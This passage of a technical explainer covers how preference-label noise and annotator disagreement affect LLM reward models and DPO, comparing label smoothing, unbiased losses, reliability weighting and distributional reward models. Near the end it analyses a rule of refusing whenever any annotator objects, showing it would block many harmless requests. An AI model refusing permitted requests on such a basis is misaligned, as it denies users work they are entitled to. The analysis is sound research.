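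Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a trade-off in DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model. A weak penalty let the chatbot learn the mistakes in the comparisons, and a strong one kept it from changing enough to unlearn the bad examples. They had more success using the comparisons to replace bad example answers and then retraining on the improved examples. A wrong comparison can still put a worse example into the data, but the chatbot is no longer trained directly to satisfy every comparison.

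### Smoothing the labels and undoing the flips

Label smoothing is the simplest correction. Instead of treating a recorded win for A as certain, training treats it as, say, 80% A and 20% B. If $L_A$ is the loss when A is the winner and $L_B$ is the loss when B is, a recorded win for A contributes

$$(1-e)\,L_A + e\,L_B$$

Smoothing stops a single label from pushing the score gap towards infinity, because the best fit to one label becomes a gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. But it in effect applies the flips a second time rather than undoing them, so a recorded share of 0.74 becomes $0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.74$, or 0.64.

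Chowdhury and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term and rescale:

$$\hat{L}(\text{A recorded}) = \frac{(1-e)\,L_A - e\,L_B}{1-2e}$$

To see why this works, suppose that the clean label is A. The dataset records A with probability $1-e$ and B with probability $e$, so the average of the numerator is

$$(1-e)\big[(1-e)L_A - eL_B\big] + e\big[(1-e)L_B - eL_A\big]$$

The two $L_B$ terms cancel. The $L_A$ terms add up to $\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]L_A$, which equals $(1-2e)L_A$. Dividing by $1-2e$ leaves $L_A$, the loss training would have used if no labels had flipped.

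| Method, with $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$ | Fitted share for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clean labels | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training on flipped labels | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Label smoothing on flipped labels | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Unbiased loss on flipped labels | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The unbiased loss is correct only on average over many labels. For a single recorded win, it falls without limit as the score gap widens, so training keeps pushing a model that can memorize its training data toward overconfidence. The developer also needs to know $e$, or at least find a value that works well by trial and error.

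A more serious problem is that the correction assumes $e$ is the same for every label. In the length-bias example, the overall error rate was 18% and the long answer's recorded share was 58%. Even with $e$ set correctly to 0.18, the unbiased loss would fit a share of $(0.58 - 0.18)/0.64$, or 0.63, which is further from the true share of 0.40 than the uncorrected 0.58.

Xu, Ye and colleagues instead train a small second model to estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using features such as length. When this probability passes 50%, training treats the recorded loser as the winner. With 40% of labels flipped in their second dataset, this method identified the better answer 70.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO, 53.9% for label smoothing and 47.7% for the unbiased loss.

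These flips suited the method because the researchers had generated them with the same type of model, using features that were partly available to the method. Without added flips, its accuracy was still the highest, at 73.1% against 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but its win rate was no better. The method is promising when a developer has a good idea of what misleads annotators. But if annotators really prefer longer answers, it could treat that preference as an error and remove it.

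### Do the corrections work on human errors?

The *AlleNoise* experiments also tested nine established methods for training on noisy labels. Several improved accuracy when the errors were artificial, by up to about 1.3 points. On the users' real mistakes, the best method improved accuracy by 0.02 points, and three made it clearly worse. All three discard examples that look mislabeled, which is risky when some categories have few correct examples.

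*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) also found that noise-handling methods don't always help text classifiers and can harm them. *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023) found gains when the errors came from an automatic labelling program. It found no significant gains when the noise came from differences between human annotators, and noted that some of these differences may be genuine disagreements rather than errors.

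Filtering can work on plain mistakes. In one collection of dialogues, many labels were missing or left over from an earlier turn. Chen and Yu dropped the labels that a separately trained model disagreed with, which raised accuracy on a cleaner test set from 39.8% to 53.7%. For preference labels, Gao and colleagues found that keeping only pairs with a clear winner helped when the errors fell mainly on closely matched pairs, but not when they were random. However, they used the gold model to decide which pairs had a clear winner, and a developer who had such a model wouldn't need the noisy labels.

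### Working out who is reliable

Corrections can also use information about who gave each label. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating annotators' error rates without knowing any correct answers. It alternates between two questions:

1. **Guess the true labels.** Start with something simple, such as the majority vote on each item.
2. **Estimate each annotator's accuracy.** Count how often each person's labels match the current guesses.
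3. **Guess again.** Recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving more weight to people who seem accurate.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that one annotator who is 90% accurate says X, and two who are 60% accurate say Y. If X is true, the first is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If Y is true, the probability of the same three labels is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. If X and Y were equally likely beforehand, then

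$$P(X) = \frac{0.144}{0.144 + 0.036} = 0.8$$

A majority vote would have chosen Y. It would take six of the less accurate annotators to outweigh the accurate one.

Each annotator's accuracy can be estimated from the labels alone because accurate annotators agree with others more often. With two equally common labels, an annotator who is 90% accurate would agree with each of two 60% accurate annotators on 58% of items, while those two would agree with each other on only 52%. The full method estimates a separate error rate for each class, so it can also correct for someone who often labels anger as frustration.

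This reasoning depends on annotators making independent mistakes. If two people share a misconception, they will often agree, and the method will rate both as accurate. In Verberne and colleagues' search study, it would have rated the outsiders as fairly reliable judges of time sensitivity and treated a searcher's own label as the outlier.

### RE-PO and reliability-aware alignment

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so annotators have no one to agree with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the chatbot in training as the second opinion. If its current scores give the recorded winner a probability $p$, and the annotator has an estimated reliability $\eta$, the probability that the label is correct is

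$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then uses $w$ as a soft label, and each annotator's reliability moves towards the average $w$ of their labels. The next table shows how strongly one label from an annotator with reliability 0.9 pulls the score gap towards the recorded winner.

| Probability the model gives the recorded winner | Confidence in the label ($w$) | Pull in ordinary training ($1-p$) | Pull in RE-PO ($w-p$) |
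|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

RE-PO gives almost no influence to the most surprising labels, which have the most influence in ordinary training. Cao and colleagues say that low-confidence labels reverse the direction of training, but the formula shows that as long as the annotator's reliability is above 50%, these labels only lose influence and do not reverse the direction.

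RE-PO usually improved results on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares a chatbot's answers with reference answers. When added to DPO, it raised the win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. The unbiased loss scored below ordinary DPO on both models, at 28.1% and 37.3%. Label smoothing beat RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method on this measure.

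Mistral's 7-point gain depends heavily on the starting reliability. A starting value of 0.9 produced that gain, while values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave win rates of about 31%, a gain of around 2.5 points. The main results use the value that did best on this same benchmark.

These training sets also had no record of who gave which label, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one annotator's. The gains therefore show that giving less weight to labels the model scores as implausible can help, but not whether RE-PO can identify unreliable annotators. In the test on MultiPref, which does use annotators' identities, RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and gave a noticeable minority of annotators low reliability. The main results for MultiPref compare RE-PO only with ordinary DPO, so they don't show how much of the gain came from telling annotators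 apart.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Huang, Zong and colleagues use several people's conflicting votes on each pair to estimate the annotators' reliability and the underlying preference together, much as Dawid and Skene did. Their method then gives more weight in training to pairs on which annotators largely agree. They report that it performs better on alignment benchmarks than widely used training methods.

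### When a minority looks unreliable

Both methods assume that each pair has one true preference, which annotators report with varying accuracy. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer, but their method still infers one preference per pair and treats annotators who often disagree with that preference as unreliable.

A dataset might have five careful annotators who never misclick, four who like long answers and one who likes short ones. Length decides 40% of the pairs, and all five agree on the rest. If the method takes the majority's choice as the truth, the four have a reliability of 100% and the fifth has 60%. The fifth then looks just like the 60% accurate annotators in the worked example, whose errors were random. Using a single reliability figure also gives less weight to this person's labels on the other 60% of pairs, where they judge as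 well as anyone.

On the pairs that length decides, ordinary training on all five votes would fit an 80% preference for the long answer, a score gap of 1.39. Reliability weighting pushes the 80% towards 100%, as if nobody liked short answers. The usual benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this loss, because picking one winner per prompt doesn't measure whether people who like short answers are now worse off. If the judge also prefers long answers, the benchmark score will go up.

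RE-PO can do the same with one label per pair. If the chatbot favors long answers when training begins, votes for short ones will look implausible and get less weight, which leaves the bias in place. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead their method to give more weight to the wrong labels. They didn't see this in their experiments, which began with models that already followed instructions well.

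An annotator's reliability may not be stable either. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the typical PluriHarms annotator gave clearly different scores to about a third of the similar prompts they saw. Some of those prompts did differ in harmfulness, so the true rate of inconsistency is lower. But if most people are consistent on some questions and not on others, a single reliability score per person will give their labels too much weight on some pairs and too little on others.

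Repeating questions would help distinguish the fifth annotator, who would give the same answers again, from a careless one. Developers can also calculate each annotator's reliability separately for different kinds of pairs. If someone looks unreliable only on pairs whose responses differ in length, they probably have different taste, and their labels on all other pairs should get full weight.

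## When should a model learn the disagreement instead of one answer?

Majority voting can erase a minority preference even if every annotator's vote counts equally. Suppose 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones. A large panel's majority vote will favor the long answer on every pair that length decides, so none of those labels will reflect the 40%'s preference. The alternative is to keep every vote and train a model to predict what share of people prefer each answer.

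### From noise to signal to an end in itself

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) made an early case for keeping annotators' individual votes. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. In one sentence, antibiotics were the first-line treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". In another, people used the insecticide DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Workers split between "treats" and "prevents" because the sentence only implies what antibiotics do. Majority labels would make the two sentences look equally clear.

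The votes can also show that the categories are badly chosen. In one of their experiments, the most popular choice across 30 sentences was "other", so the list of relations didn't suit the text. Similarly, if a bank's annotators keep splitting between "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate", the two categories may not be distinct enough.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) coined the term "human label variation" for legitimate differences between labels, and sorted methods into those that resolve the variation and those that embrace it. Xu and colleagues go further and call the variation a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. They argue that preference labels carry people's values into systems that many others use, so the labels should preserve the range of those values. This reason for keeping the votes doesn't depend on performance, so it holds even when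 majority labels work just as well.

That argument depends on who the annotators are. A 60/40 split among a few hundred paid workers may not exist among a chatbot's users, and there is little reason to preserve it for its own sake. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators the way survey researchers recruit respondents, with quotas for different groups, and they accept that this costs more.

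### When people accept several answers

A forced choice also hides cases where people find more than one answer acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which someone could date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on local and often value-laden topics. Three participants saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers had majority approval, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of those three participants accepted.

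Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each verdict were random, with an independent 65% chance of approval, two or more answers would win a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. The 79% therefore doesn't show that the approvals reflect distinct cultural views. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of that, though harder to measure.

The study does show a problem with labeling one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected" in training data, since the rejected answer may be acceptable. But if most people accept both answers, a chatbot that gives either one will disappoint few of them. It will disappoint more people when each answer pleases one group and annoys another.

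### How a reward model combines different tastes

A developer who keeps every vote but trains an ordinary reward model still ends up with one ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the Bradley–Terry model then ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count, which scores each answer by its average share of the vote against the other candidates.

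Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training has found the best fit when changing any single score no longer helps. If training compares all pairs equally often, this happens when every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}} = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

The sums run over all the candidates, and an answer scores half a win against itself. The right side adds up the vote shares that $y$ receives against its opponents, and the left side adds up the shares that the model predicts. Since the left side rises with $r_y$, an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

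With this, the answer that most people rank first can lose. Suppose five people rank three replies to the necklace question: the word "Gold", the 53-word answer and the 356-word answer. Their rankings follow the pattern of a colour example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

| | "Gold" | 53 words | 356 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people rank it | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Two people rank it | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
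| Votes against the other two replies | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

"Gold" beats each of the other answers by three votes to two, but the 53-word answer has the highest Borda count and so gets the highest score. The fitted model gives it a 58% chance of beating "Gold", although only 40% of people prefer it to "Gold".

The 53-word answer may be a good winner, because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, which its critics call bland. The rule's dependence on the other candidates is harder to defend. If the developer had never generated the 356-word answer, which nobody ranks first, "Gold" would have won. Adding several paraphrases of one answer can also change the ranking, and chatbots produce paraphrases easily.

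Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule again. Answers then rank by how many pairs they win, and "Gold" wins both of its pairs. So a developer who thinks of majority voting as routine cleaning may be choosing which answer the chatbot learns to send.

The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Real reward models also have to score answers outside their training data, so they can't set each score freely. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

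People who know the rule can also exploit it. If two of the three "Gold" supporters falsely vote for the 356-word answer over the 53-word one, the 53-word answer drops to five votes and "Gold" wins with six. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but users who want to influence a product might.

### Votes don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. A reward model trained on the users' votes learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

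Say 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it then benefits users by an average of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points. If the 20% gained only 1 point, users would lose 0.6 points on average, yet 80% would vote against mentioning it in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit. They also warn that a system that favours whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

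Keeping all the votes shows how many people disagree, but not how much the choice matters to them. Annotators can partly indicate this by marking their preferences as slight or strong.

### Training on proportions

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on soft labels. If a share $q$ of annotators chose A and the model predicts a probability $p$, the penalty is

$$-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

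which is lowest when $p = q$. For a 60/40 split, a prediction of 60% has a penalty of 0.67 and a prediction of 99% has one of 1.85. Both predictions name the same winner, so they get the same accuracy score. Plank noticed that most papers with new methods for learning from disagreement still tested them against a single correct label, which can hide the main benefit.

Evidence that soft labels improve accuracy is mixed. Plank reported that they showed more promise for images than for language, but that there was little evidence overall. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared small reward models trained on majority labels and on soft labels from MultiPref. Soft labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 75.9% to 71.7% but raised it on a second benchmark, PPE-P, from 57.1% to 59.3%.

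The predicted probabilities on PPE-P improved more clearly, with their average squared error falling from 0.295 to 0.236. The model trained on majority labels was so overconfident that its error was higher than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%.

Soft labels are limited because a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. The two scores are equal when the answers are nearly identical, and also when people split evenly between a refusal and a full reply. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which pair is divisive.

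### Giving each answer a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' solution is to predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64% of the time. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent an answer that people either love or hate.

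They tested both on Anthropic's preference data, in which half the labels favour the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. When they trained the mean-and-variance model on each half separately, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on one half and 77% on the other. When they trained it on both halves together, this fell to 53%, so the model had detected the conflict between the two kinds of label without being given any information about it.

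The spread is useful only if the developer acts on it. The researchers tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one. An ordinary model did so for 25.1% of prompts, and the version with fixed scores for 32.1%. Judging each reply by the bottom 1% of its predicted scores cut the latter rate to 13.4%. With this method, the model picked the more helpful answer 66.2% of the time, two points less than the ordinary model. But the researchers had created this disagreement by mixing two sets of instructions, and differences of taste are rarely so clear-cut.

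### Can these models find the pairs that divide people?

Zhang and colleagues ran a harder test on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where the disagreements arose naturally. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A good model should predict which answer annotators prefer and identify the pairs where some annotators significantly prefer one answer and others significantly prefer the other.

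They measured the second ability with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen undivided pair. Guessing scores 0.5. For ordinary models, they treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as the sign of division.

Their own mean-and-variance model learns from ties and from the strength of preferences, which the earlier version does not use. It predicts a tie when two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference when they differ by up to 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. It also accounts for annotators' tendency to score similar answers alike. Another model predicts the distribution of annotators' helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

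| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, already trained | 65.1% | 0.49 | – | – |
| Nemotron, already trained | 63.8% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Single predicted score, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.49 |
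| Single predicted score, all labels | – | – | 67.5% | 0.48 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and variance | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Spread of scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

None of the ordinary models did better than chance at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, even when trained on every annotator's vote. Zhang and colleagues' distributional models scored 0.58 to 0.65 on this task and had almost the same accuracy as the ordinary models. The earlier method improved less and was much less accurate.

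These gains are modest. If the test sets contain the same share of divided pairs as the full datasets, each has about 55 to 75 of them, and an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. The 0.65 is well above chance, but the 0.58 is only about two standard errors above it.

Even 0.65 is weak for a filter. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are divided, and a developer accepts false alarms on 15% of the rest. If the model's ratings for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it will find about 46 of the divided pairs and wrongly flag about 128 others. Roughly a quarter of the flags would be right, compared with 15% if the developer flagged pairs at random. That could help the developer choose pairs to send to more annotators, but it isn't accurate enough to decide on its own which requests get special treatment.

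### Why comparisons alone do not fix the variance

If a model predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, comparisons alone can't fix the scale of either. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the fraction inside $\Phi$ the same, so every predicted vote stays the same, as it also does when a constant is added to all the means. We therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether a standard deviation of 2 is large, or from a single pair which of its two answers divides people. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the means and spreads that such a model learned were strongly correlated, so the spread added little separate information.

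Fang and colleagues add two fixed reference points, which they call anchors. Besides the comparisons, training uses labels for whether each answer clears a low bar $\tau_1$, such as "acceptable", and a high bar $\tau_2$, such as "good". Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the numbers whose cumulative normal probabilities equal the shares that clear each bar. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

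With the bar for "acceptable" at 0 and the bar for "good" at 1, if 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If 97.7% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, $z_1$ is about 2, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only 0.5. The two answers are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the first.

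After training on MultiPref, the versions with anchors scored 78.4% to 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same type of model without anchors. On PPE-P, they were no more accurate than the ordinary model with soft labels. When trained on HelpSteer3, the versions with anchors improved on both benchmarks.

The anchors in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. An automated score for each answer doesn't show how much people disagree about that answer, which is what the variance should measure. The experiments also didn't include a comparison with an ordinary reward model trained on the same extra scores, so the gains may come from a stronger model's help rather than from the better-defined variance. Asking several people whether each answer is acceptable and whether it is good would be a fairer test of the idea.

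### Predicting particular people

A spread of labels shows that people differ, but not who prefers what. Models of individual annotators try to predict each person's preferences. Xu and Jurgens describe one family of these models that processes the text once and then has a separate output for each annotator. This approach needs many labels per person. Another family represents each annotator as a list of numbers that the model learns during training, so people who label similarly get similar lists. It can cover thousands of annotators who each gave only a few labels.

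Estimates of individual preferences work better if they stay close to the group average for people with few labels. Suppose 40% of people's choices favour short answers, and a new annotator has chosen the short answer four times out of five. If the group average counts as much as ten labels, the estimate for this person is $(4+4)/(5+10)$, or 53%. If the person had chosen the short answer 80 times out of 100, the estimate would be 76%.

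A developer can combine such predictions into a simulated panel and choose its members, for example to match the people who will use the system. Models can also use age, politics or other group details, though the gains may be limited.

Personalised reward models apply the same idea to users. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable that represents each user's preferences and adjust the reward to fit. They argue that averaging over users gives inaccurate rewards and serves some subgroups badly. However, the follow-up with PRISM participants suggested that the benefit may be small in practice.

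### Is the disagreement worth learning?

Some of the disagreement these methods preserve is error or random choice, which can't be told apart from real differences in taste when each person votes only once on an item. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, and Plank calls separating errors from real variation an open challenge.

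Defenders of variation would still discard some of it. Aroyo and Welty label a worker as low quality if that person consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with anyone else. They first remove the least clear sentences, so that nobody is penalized for getting a confusing batch. Unlike weighting by reliability, this rule can spare a minority whose members agree with one another, but it doesn't distinguish a lone dissenter from a careless worker.

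Most datasets also have too few labels per item. Aroyo and Welty found that the spread of answers stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, while MultiPref has four annotators per pair. With four votes, a pair that divides the population evenly will look unanimous one time in eight. A model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs, since it doesn't need an accurate split for each one. This works only if the text reveals why people disagree, and Zhang and colleagues' AUROC figures suggest that current reward models are poor at detecting those reasons.

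Collecting more information from each person may help more than recruiting more people. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of tastes in a population, while one is not. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) likewise argue that choices between two answers aren't enough when annotators' tastes differ, and argue for collecting preferences over three.

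### A system that has to reply

A deployed chatbot must still send something, so knowing about a split is useful only if it changes what the chatbot does. Asking a question is worthwhile when

$$\text{chance of sending the wrong answer} \times \text{cost of a wrong answer} > \text{cost of asking}$$

If 40% of users want the other answer, asking which one a user wants is worthwhile when the question inconveniences them less than 40% as much as a wrong answer would. If only 5% want it, the threshold falls to 5%. The chatbot therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the split, and a single score for each answer doesn't reliably provide one.

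Offering alternatives avoids the delay. A short answer to the necklace question could end with an offer to go through the other factors, which would suit the hurried shopper and let the careful one read more with a single click. This works for disagreements about length and for many ambiguous requests, but not when people disagree about whether the chatbot should help at all.

For those cases, a developer can publish a rule and follow it. Zhang and colleagues mention the policy of refusing if any user thinks the chatbot should. Such a rule is predictable, and outsiders can object to it, but a single mistaken vote is enough to cause a refusal. If each annotator wrongly votes to refuse a harmless request 5% of the time, a panel of four will block 19% of harmless requests and a panel of 15 will block 54%. Requiring a minimum share of votes to refuse, such as a quarter, would keep refusals from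 becoming more frequent just because more people were asked.

Halpern and colleagues also discuss choosing the reply at random, with probabilities based on the votes. Their preferred lottery mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But if one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it. In the necklace example, it would send "Gold" every time, even to the two of the five people who rank that answer last.
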